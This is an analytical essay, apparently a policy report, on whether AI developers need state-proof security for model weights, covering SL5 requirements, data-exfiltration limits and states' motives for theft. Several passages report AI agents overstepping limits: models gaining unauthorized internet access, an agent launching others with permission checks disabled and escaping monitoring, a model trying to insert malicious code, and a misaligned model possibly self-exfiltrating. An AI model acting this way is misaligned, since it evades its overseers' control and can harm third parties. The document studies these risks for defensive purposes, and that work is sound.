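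There is little sign of this in the public record so far. By Epoch AI's estimates, open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average from the start of 2023 until October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. UK AISI found that their lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed, and Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. But these comparisons cover only released models, and a lead from automated research would show up inside the companies first. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from their many users.

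China's shortage of computing power is another reason to expect a longer lag. The Bloomberg analysts say American companies rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese companies use leaner methods and may give up some performance. If costs at the frontier keep multiplying, efficiency may no longer make up for the shortage. So far, however, following has taken much less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as high. Distillation may be one reason. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to keep China from taking the lead than from following a few months behind.

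Open-weight developers may also withhold dangerous abilities. Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If every open-weight developer did the same for biology, and users could not restore the missing abilities, the lag on weapons tasks could be years even while the general lag stayed at three months. But a state needs only one capable model whose developer left those abilities in, and governments had not prevented the release of such models by late 2026. Mozilla reports that Washington considered but rejected a ban on open weights, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not yet cover open ones.

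### What defenders can do with a few months

Even a short delay helps if people use it to prepare. UK AISI describes the cyber lag as "preparation time", in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example of how little time attackers need. GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A developer that normally ships a fix within weeks could fix many weaknesses in four extra months.

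Biological defenses take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A state that uses a stolen model to design a new pathogen will keep its genome secret, so defenders could prepare only with general measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving ventilation and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They could start these in four months but not finish them.

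The delay also helps only if defenders know that they need to prepare. Releasing a powerful model shows everyone what is coming, but if the company keeps it secret, few people outside the company know that the delay has begun. A company that uses the delay to justify its security spending should therefore tell the relevant government agencies what the model can do, so that they can prepare.

### When the argument holds

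The argument is strongest for a model that customers can already use, when an open-weight model matches it on weapons tasks or soon will. It also requires that nobody has a good use for any months left before the open-weight model catches up, and that better security would either arrive too late or cost more than the delay is worth. Under those conditions, a crash program to reach SL5 for that one model would be a poor use of money. Cheaper measures could still be worthwhile, since a short delay would be enough to justify their cost.

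The argument that spreading capability makes state-proof security less valuable fails if a company has a large private lead, if automated research is widening that lead, or if open-weight developers succeed in keeping dangerous abilities out of their models. It also fails, regardless of the lag, if a few months of access would be enough for a state to finish a weapon that could kill millions. At the end of 2026, companies were increasingly keeping their most capable models to themselves. For those models, the published lag of three to ten months is too uncertain to justify giving up on strong security, assuming such security is possible.

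## Can any developer keep out a top-tier state?

As of December 2026, no leading AI company had shown that it could keep its model weights from a state determined to steal them, and Anthropic says that none can yet. It is less clear whether a company could do so in a few years. Security engineers know most of the measures this would require. But some need chips that nobody sells yet, others may need background checks that only a government can run, and nearly all would slow the company down.

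### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 was well below what it would take to keep out China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

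Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact rating, since outsiders can't see most of a company's defenses and may rate it too low or too high. But the objection doesn't show that Anthropic is close to state-proof, and the company doesn't claim to be. In a risk report that August, Faisal writes, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of new zero-days as outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure against such attackers, though it was investing heavily to reach that level of security.

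A blog post on the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls that protect the weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access, lists of permitted software, physical security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the controls without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

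Anthropic expects it to get harder to keep out top-tier states. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and each new site is another place to attack. AI also improves attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defenses. Finally, as developers check customers more strictly and make their models harder to distill, states find it harder to get what they want through ordinary accounts, so theft becomes more attractive. A developer that succeeds in blocking misuse by customers may therefore need better protection for its weights.

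In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The episode shows that suppliers' staff could gain access to the models without a state's resources, but it is not evidence that the controls on the weights failed, because the contractors could only use the models and did not reach the weights.

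### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* translates RAND's top security level into specific requirements. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force developed it with a technical group of about 100 people from AI labs, government and data center companies. The acknowledgments, which do not imply endorsement, include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

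Isolation protects against hackers who work over the internet. Under the draft, a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Several sites could share this network, but only through pairs of encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. But isolation can fail through simple error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a supplier had misconfigured a test environment and the models could reach the internet. An SL5 network would have far stricter checks, but people would still have to configure it.

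Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer places to guard and lowers the risk that someone finds a forgotten copy. RAND advised companies in 2024 to move all copies onto a few closely monitored systems. The SL5 draft puts them in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside the isolated network, each within a single building. All work that touches the weights has to happen there, including training, running the model and studying its internals. An enclave may run only software that the company has tested and digitally signed, which makes it harder for intruders to run their own.

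The chips themselves need protection because they must decrypt the weights to compute with them. The draft calls for chips that block the surrounding server from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange with one another, resist physical tampering and can prove which software they are running. An attacker who took over the server would then still not have the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design their protections to withstand physical attack. Current products also don't stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations into one that leaks data. The draft mentions two promising approaches to this problem, including a 2024 research design.

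Physical protection guards against break-ins, eavesdropping and the interception of faint signals from electronic equipment. The task force adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The secure area would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety codes require them, double-door entrances that admit only authorized people, and no wireless devices. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes, or within 15 if the secrets were in approved containers. The racks around the chips would need to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, letting through at most one ten-billionth of their power. These measures would not stop soldiers, so a developer that fears an armed raid depends on its government for protection.

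Personnel vetting is the main defense against bribery, blackmail and planted agents. The draft sorts staff into five levels by how much access they have. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. Applicants would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would screen staff again every 13 to 18 months. Those with more access would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and the most trusted would accept restrictions after leaving the company. But a private employer can check only records it may lawfully see, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how it monitors staff. The task force leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, which is a serious gap because planting an agent is one of the strongest methods available to a top-priority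 operation.

Supply-chain security protects against parts, software and data tampered with before they arrive. The company would keep an inventory of its suppliers, inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, and buy from several suppliers where it can, though few sell the most advanced AI chips. Training data is a harder problem, because outside text may contain material designed to plant a hidden behavior in the model. The draft requires the company to screen all outside data in a separate area before using it, but says the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. More spending on buildings and guards would not fix this weakness, which will remain until researchers find a better method.

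### A worked example of an outgoing-data limit

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even if the other defenses fail, because the weights are enormous and most of what a model produces is small. Hardware at the enclave's boundary restricts how much data can leave each second. The time a thief would need is

*T* = *S* / (*f* × *B*),

where *S* is the size of the weights, *B* is the limit and *f* is the share of the limit that the thief can use without anyone noticing.

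A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If outbound traffic is limited to one megabyte per second, a thief who used the entire allowance would need two million seconds, or 23 days, to copy it. Someone would notice, because the company's own work would stop. A thief who hid in 1 percent of the traffic would need more than six years. The defender also has to allow for compression, since a copy with less precise numbers may be nearly as useful and take up a quarter of the space.

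| Limit per second | Thief uses all of it | Thief uses 1 percent | Thief uses 1 percent and compresses the copy to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days | 58 days |
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 6.3 years | 19 months |
| 100 kilobytes | 231 days | 63 years | 16 years |
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 634 years | 158 years |

The SL5 draft sets no figure and tells each company to choose a limit that suits its models. The limit only has to delay a thief until the model is no longer worth stealing. If open-weight developers publish an equivalent within three to ten months, as most published estimates suggest, a delay of 19 months is enough. A model years ahead of any public model would need a tighter limit.

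Another reason to keep few copies is that each enclave has its own limit. If a company runs the same weights in ten enclaves, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each, which would cut the 19 months to 58 days.

The limit also doesn't apply to a disk that someone carries out of the building. The draft allows encrypted disks for moving large files between enclaves, so it relies on guards and on staff working in pairs to keep other disks from leaving. And the limit doesn't protect secrets that fit on a few pages, such as a better training method. A state that learned the method could train its own model without taking the weights.

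### Customers and fast research

A company that sells access to a model and produces a million tokens per second sends out about four megabytes per second, at roughly four bytes per token, so it cannot set its limit on outgoing data any lower. A thief who hid the compressed copy in 1 percent of that traffic could remove it in about five months. With ten times as many customers, the same share would take about two weeks. Images and video need far more data than text, so they would make it even harder to set a meaningful limit.

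The company can reduce what leaves the enclave, for instance by passing on only the model's final answer and not its written reasoning. But the SL5 draft mostly avoids the problem, because the public can't reach any part of its isolated network. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own research, where the model is worth more inside the company than as a product. RAND's 2024 version made an exception for serving customers. A developer could keep its weapons-capable model for itself and sell a weaker one to the public, but it would give up much of the income that pays for the security.

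Research would also slow down. AI researchers often change a few lines of code, run them and change them again. The draft bans this interactive programming inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the protected weights. Studying a model's internals requires that access, so some safety research would be among the work slowed most.

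Training across several sites may be impossible. The chips in a large training run exchange updates continually, but enclaves in different buildings would not be allowed a direct connection, and any data over the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. The task force suggests a speculative option for one kind of training, in which sites would exchange updates by disk once a day. It lists this among its main open questions and asks whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to replace the disks.

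Even a moderate slowdown could erase a company's lead. If security made research a quarter slower, the company would make nine months of progress in a year. A rival working at the old pace would gain three months on it, which is about as long as the shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sella Nevo expects that only a few projects would need access to the weights, which would make the loss smaller. It would be larger if researchers had to wait for access at every step.

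### Time and money

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 would probably require years of research and help from the national security community. Later estimates range from two to three years, for Nevo's national program, to five years of research and development, as a forum post suggested. RAND has since found that SL5 data centers could be built today, but this finding covers only sites that run finished models.

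The SL5 Task Force's goal is for leading companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Chip security has perhaps the least flexible schedule, because manufacturers have to include it before they finish a design, and companies can't add it to chips they already own.

Companies have so far accepted only much shorter pauses. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic put off its next frontier pre-training run until at least January 2027. A delay of weeks or months gives a company time to fix known weaknesses and tighten access, but not to build a new kind of data center or wait for a new generation of chips.

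Defense also costs far more than a single attack. RAND's top class of operation has a budget of up to $1 billion, while Nevo put the cost of his program at tens of billions. Secure buildings protect every model inside them for years, though, and an attacker may have to pay again for each new attempt, so the gap is smaller than those figures suggest. But one company would still find the expense hard to justify when most of the benefit goes to the public. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the measures that would do most for AI security. Joint public and private investment came sixth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, which suggests that these experts don't expect defenses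 alone to be enough. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

### How reliable state-proof security would be

RAND defines SL5 only loosely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines it as security under which a leading state's top-priority effort to steal the weights would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years.

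If the risk is constant, the chance of theft in one year is 1 − √*F*, where *F* is the chance that the effort fails over two years. This is about 5 to 11 percent.

| Period of continuous effort | Chance of theft if 80 percent of two-year efforts fail | Chance of theft if 90 percent fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 3% |
| One year | 11% | 5% |
| Two years | 20% | 10% |
| Five years | 43% | 23% |

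Even at this level, a state that kept trying for five years would have between a one-in-four and a two-in-five chance of success. If two states tried independently for two years, the chance that at least one would succeed is 19 to 36 percent. These figures assume, however, that a state makes the theft a top priority. If there is only an even chance that any state will, the two-year risk falls by half. The risk would also probably change over time. A large operation may spend its first year recruiting people and finding a way in, so a new model at a newly secured site would be safest at the start. At an older site, the attacker may already have done that work.

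Greenblatt's standard is much more demanding than it sounds, because it applies to all routes together. RAND's best rating for a route still allows an attacker a 20 percent chance of success. An attacker with that chance on one route from each of RAND's nine groups would succeed overall 87 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent. To hold the overall chance to 20 percent, the defender would have to hold each of the nine routes to about 2.4 percent. Holding it to 10 percent would require about 1.2 percent on each. Real attempts are not independent, and discovering one might alert the company to the others. Still, a defense can earn RAND's best rating on every route and fall well short of state-proof security.

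A company also could not prove by testing that it had reached SL5. To be 95 percent confident that a top-priority operation has less than a 20 percent chance of success, the company would need to withstand 14 independent operations of that kind in a row, or 29 for less than a 10 percent chance. Each operation could take years and cost up to $1 billion. Smaller tests, such as the quarterly government exercises that Nevo proposes, would reveal weaknesses and show that a company had not reached SL5, but a claim that it had would always depend partly on engineering judgment.

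This level of protection would still be a large improvement. Based on scores from RAND's experts, a top-priority operation that tried several routes into an average technology company would almost certainly succeed. Reducing the chance of success to 10 or 20 percent might also persuade a state that the attempt isn't worth a billion dollars. But a developer can't currently guarantee that its weights are safe, however much it spends.

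### Whether AI helps the thief or the guard

AI models can now find and exploit software flaws, which changes the work of both attackers and defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling on governments and technology companies to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). The signatories thought defenders had only a "limited window" to do so (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026).

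Attackers with modest resources seem to have gained the most from AI so far. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI's help in attacking faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation is a greater danger than the number of new flaws. CyberScoop describes one of the report's cases, in which two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated system that produced more than a dozen potential zero-days in a month. Anthropic thinks security researchers can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was responsible.

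This makes RAND's scale harder to apply, because it classifies attackers by their resources as of 2024. If AI can do the work of several specialists, a criminal group with $1 million may now be able to do what once took a state $10 million. A company that met SL3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since may no longer stop the attackers SL3 was meant to stop.

AI probably helps the leading cyber powers less, since even their standard operations were already good at exploiting software flaws. It matters more for states with middling intelligence services, which may include many of those that CBRN-4 described, because it may give them the skill they lacked. The security requirement would then have to cover more attackers, even if the strongest attacker were no more capable than before.

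Defenders have two advantages of their own. A leading developer has its newest model before anyone else does and can search its own systems for flaws first. Anthropic did something similar for other organizations in 2026, when it kept its Mythos 5 model from general release and used it in Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The defender can also choose how much software to run. If *n* undiscovered flaws lie between an attacker and the weights, and the attacker has a chance *q* of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is

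1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding with each, the attacker gets in 63 percent of the time. If AI raises the chance per flaw to 5 percent, the attacker gets in more than 99 percent of the time. But if the defender removes most of the software and fixes flaws in the rest until only five remain, the attacker's overall chance drops to 23 percent, even at 5 percent per flaw. A Weight Enclave that runs a small amount of signed code could benefit from AI in this way. An ordinary company network, with thousands of laptops and outside services, has far too much software for that and will probably become easier to break into.

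Isolation delays software fixes, because every update must be screened before it reaches the network. As AI shortens the time between the publication of a fix and an attack that exploits the flaw, companies will have to screen updates faster without becoming careless.

AI agents inside the company can also act as insiders. The SL5 draft warns that a misaligned or compromised model might try to copy itself out, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this. Many of the defenses against states, including the limit on outgoing data, would help, but only if they were applied to the agents as well. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch others with their permission checks switched off, and the company's automated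 monitoring did not cover them. Staff found out only because one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake. An agent that quietly copied files would not have drawn attention in the same way. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

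One theft could also make the next easier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten of 122 attempts at one task, a model took unauthorized action against real targets, and in the most serious case Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A state that stole such a model could remove its safeguards and use it against other developers and their suppliers.

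AI gives the least help to both a leading state and the defender on the routes where a top-priority operation has its biggest advantage, such as placing an agent in the company or getting into a guarded building. A developer could use AI to remove nearly every flaw from the software around its weights, and a trusted employee could still steal them. The unsolved problem of how private companies can vet their staff may therefore matter more to security against states than the contest over software flaws.

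## Do states steal models for weapons or for general advantage?

Defenses that could keep out a top-tier state take years to build, so a developer has to guess well in advance when such a state will try to break in. The case for the security requirement is that governments will want a model once it can substantially help a national weapons program, so the developer should be ready by then. But such a model can also do many other things that governments want. If they would steal a model to help their industries, spies or AI researchers, they will try earlier, and a developer that waits for the weapons threshold will be too late.

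### What else a government would want

Banerjee's short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists weapons development as one of several motives for theft. Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to overtake the leader. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) likewise describes a scenario in which a state steals an American company's most powerful model to become a global superpower.

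Intelligence services could use a stolen model in their own work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, which it could not have done if the group had run its own copy. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption, as some did in 2026, would be even more useful to an agency that intercepts messages.

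A government may also want a copy that nobody else can switch off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend lawful precautions, such as negotiated guarantees and open-weight models, but a government with a good hacking service could steal a model instead.

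Most of these uses become valuable before a model can help expert weapons scientists, so the weapons threshold is a poor guide to when states will try to steal a model. Announcing that a model has crossed that threshold could encourage theft, because a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to work out which model is worth stealing.

Still, a valuable model is not always worth stealing. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but he doubts it would if open-weight models are only a few months behind. A state that wants help with ordinary software or office work can buy access to a model, download one or copy one through distillation. Just Security says disclosures in February 2026 documented distillation on an industrial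 scale. A billion-dollar operation to get the same help a few months sooner would not be worth the money. The case that states steal models for general advantage is therefore strongest for unreleased models, particularly those that speed up research.

### What past thefts show about motive

There is no direct evidence about why states would steal model weights, because no theft of weights has been confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a theft could have stayed secret. The nearest evidence about motives comes from thefts of other things.

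Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019, began taking confidential files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He stole thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) says prosecutors pointed to plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs.

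A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stand, and the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

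The case fits the general-advantage account. Ding apparently wanted to build a business, and he began the theft in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before any leading developer had published a weapons threshold. The US government treated the theft as a strategic matter, although it had nothing to do with weapons. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to its financial backer, citing the danger of trade secret theft to the economy, foreign policy and national security (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)).

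But the case involved one employee rather than an intelligence service, and the ruling concerned only what prosecutors could prove Ding knew, so it doesn't show what China's government wanted. Ding had also applied to a talent program that the government sponsored. Court cases also overrepresent clumsy thieves, who are the easiest to catch. A professional operation to obtain a model for a weapons laboratory would probably never reach court.

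The best historical example of a state stealing secrets for a weapon is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing information to Soviet intelligence in Britain in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, about a month before the United States first tested one. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it one to two years. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and the program was also held back by a shortage of uranium, which stolen documents could not fix.

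Most recent estimates put open-weight models three to ten months behind closed ones, so one to two years is a long head start. If a stolen model saved a weapons program that much time, most governments would consider the theft important even if the program would eventually have succeeded without it. Soviet intelligence had a source inside the Manhattan Project well before there was a working weapon to protect, so security added after the first test would have come too late.

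The Soviet case shows that a state will run a patient operation to get weapons knowledge. But the atomic bomb had one main use while a model has thousands, so the case can't show how much more a state would want a model because it helps with weapons. The targets of attempted thefts would be better evidence. If attackers mostly go after training methods, chip designs and models for research, general advantage is the likelier motive. If attempts rise sharply when a model does well on biology tests, even though its other abilities have barely changed, weapons matter more. Companies and intelligence agencies may have such evidence, but they have published very little of it.

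### How weapons uplift changes the stakes

The weapons threshold can be defended even if states steal models for general advantage. Weapons uplift can determine how bad a theft would be without affecting whether it happens. Similarly, a pharmacy owner should lock up the poisons even if a burglar might break in only for the cash.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a $3 billion security program would reduce the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 5 percent. A theft would do $10 billion of harm before the model can help with weapons and $100 billion afterward, because a state could then also use it to develop a pandemic weapon. The program would prevent an expected $1.5 billion of harm in the first case and $15 billion in the second, so it is worth its cost only once the model can help with weapons, even though the chance of a theft is the same in both cases.

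The company's expected saving is $0.6 billion in both cases, because a secret copy in a foreign weapons laboratory takes no customers from it. A company therefore has some commercial reason to guard against thieves who want general advantage, but almost none to spend more once its model becomes dangerous in other hands. This is probably the best argument for a rule tied to weapons.

The argument is weaker if the other consequences of a theft are just as grave. A state that stole a model capable of automating AI research might gain a lasting military advantage, which some people would consider worse than a better bioweapons program. For them, theft would already do enormous harm before models could help state weapons programs. Anthropic's 2025 policy was closer to this view than its emphasis on weapons suggests, since it required ASL-4 security more firmly for models that could accelerate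 AI research than for models that could help state weapons programs.

The harm also depends on who steals the model. A theft adds less danger if the state already has excellent weapons scientists. The state also has to be able to run the model for the theft to add any danger.

### The hardware a thief would need

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot published in July 2026, gives an idea of the hardware needed to run a stolen frontier model, because anyone can examine its files. At two bytes per parameter, which is common in training, its 2.78 trillion parameters take up about 5.56 terabytes, and just holding them would require more than 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Moonshot released the weights in a compressed form of about 1.4 terabytes. Even so, the official advice is to use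 at least 64 accelerators, as the Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026) explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. Together they cost more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load.

The blogger argued that a small business should not try this. For a government, the cost is trivial, and the hardware would use only as much power as a few dozen homes. A government would have more trouble getting the chips, if export controls apply, and finding engineers who can make them work together. A closed model may also be larger than Kimi K3, and a thief would have to recreate some of the software that the developer uses to run it.

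A rough calculation shows how much work such a cluster could do. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and each of those takes about two arithmetic operations. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the software achieves 5 percent of that, the cluster produces

(64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.05) / (2 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 15,000 tokens a second.

That is enough for about 300 AI agents working around the clock at 50 tokens a second each, which would be plenty for a weapons laboratory. But giving one agent to each of ten million workers would take more than two million chips, costing around $80 billion. Speeding up AI research also takes a lot of hardware, because researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for the model.

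A state's hardware limits what it can do with a stolen model. China could use one across its economy and in its AI companies. A poor or heavily sanctioned state could not, and would get most of the value from uses that need only a few hundred agents, such as hacking and weapons research. Because computing power is concentrated in two countries, other states are less likely to steal a model for general advantage, but this concentration does little to prevent them from using one for weapons.

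### The best thieves and the neediest programs

The states best able to steal a well-guarded model mostly have mature arsenals already. The United States, Russia and China have had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, and they are unlikely to learn much from a model about building them. The states that would gain more have fewer experts and usually weaker intelligence services.

| | Leading cyber power with a mature arsenal | Isolated state with skilled hackers, such as North Korea | State with a weapons program but weak hackers |
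|---|---|---|---|
| Can it steal the weights? | Probably, from companies as they are now | Possibly, through a careless supplier or a planted employee | Not without help |
| Can it run them? | Yes, and China could do so on a large scale | Probably on a few clusters | On a few clusters, if it can get the chips |
| Does it need the help? | Little for nuclear weapons, possibly more for new biological ones | Moderately, and mostly outside nuclear design | The most |
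| Might it pass them on? | Rarely, and perhaps only as answers | Yes, for money or favors | Less likely, though others could steal its copy |

The mismatch is smaller for biological weapons. A country with a large nuclear arsenal doesn't necessarily have a good bioweapons program. The Soviet Union had a huge secret bioweapons program, but the United States gave up its offensive program in 1969. The US State Department has assessed for several years that both Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. If a model could design pathogens that no existing team could, even the most advanced program would benefit from it.

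North Korea is the clearest case of a state that wants better weapons and has the skill to steal. It tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. In February 2025, according to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which is more than the budget RAND assumes for a top-priority state operation. North Korea has also placed many of its citizens in remote technology jobs at Western companies under false names, a cheap way to get agents hired.

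RAND defines its highest class of attacker by more than money, though. North Korea's best-known thefts have relied more on tricking employees and compromising suppliers than on advanced technical methods. Limits on outgoing data and isolated networks should therefore work better against North Korea than against China or the United States. A company at SL4 might well keep North Korea out, but OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly near SL3 and might not.

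North Korea could probably run a model it stole. *North Korea Uses Banned Nvidia GPUs to Supercharge Crypto Theft Efforts*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the country already has restricted Nvidia chips. One report is weak evidence, but a country that can steal $1.5 billion could afford 64 chips hundreds of times over, and a shipment that small would be hard for customs officers to catch.

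How North Korea would use the model is less obvious. Its scientists have already built working nuclear bombs, so they may most need help with production, materials and missiles. The government might well use a stolen model first for hacking, which brings in money quickly. American officials and United Nations experts have long said that North Korea spends stolen funds on its weapons programs. A model stolen for general advantage could therefore help those programs through both the money and its scientific advice, so North Korea's original motive makes little practical difference.

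### What happens if the thief shares the model

A state that cannot steal a model might get it from one that can. Nuclear technology has spread this way. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them in its own program, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Libya gave up its program in 2003, it handed over a warhead design that had originally come from China.

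Model weights are easier to pass on than centrifuges because the seller keeps its own copy and the buyer does not need thousands of precisely machined parts. North Korea seems the most likely seller, since it has sold missiles to several countries and helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

A leading power that shared a stolen model would lose control over who else got it, and an ally's carelessness could expose the theft. Banerjee says a developer can train its model to give a secret response to a passphrase, then use the phrase to check whether a suspect model is its own. He raises this for a thief who publishes the model or sells public access to it. A private copy in an ally's laboratory would be harder to test, but the thief couldn't be sure that it would stay there. A leading power could instead run the model itself and give an ally only the answers, as the original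 company does with its customers. This would help the ally's weapons program and might be much more common than handing over the weights.

How much security a weapons-capable model needs depends partly on how likely a state that steals it is to share it. In the invented example below, the danger is that a state with a middling weapons program obtains the model, either by stealing it or by getting it from a leading power that stole it.

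| Protection | Chance that the middling state steals it | Chance that the leading power steals it | Chance that the middling state gets it, if 1 in 20 such thefts leads to sharing | The same, if half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company defenses | 10% | 50% | 12% | 33% |
| SL4 | 1% | 40% | 3% | 21% |
| SL5 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% | 5% |

If leading powers rarely share a stolen model or its answers, SL4 removes about three quarters of the danger, because it stops the middling state from stealing the model directly. SL5 still helps, but has much less risk left to remove. If leading powers share half the time, SL4 removes only about a third of the danger, and most of the rest comes from a thief that SL4 was not meant to stop. The case for state-proof security on weapons grounds therefore depends on how freely the leading powers would share, unless they need the model's help themselves.

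A state that steals a model may also fail to protect it. If Chinese intelligence stole a model from an American company, spies from other countries, including the United States, would try to reach it on Chinese servers. If a government gives the model to dozens of laboratories and companies, one of them may let it leak. So even if a great power would never deliberately help another country's weapons program, a model it stole could still reach that program accidentally.

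### When strong security should begin

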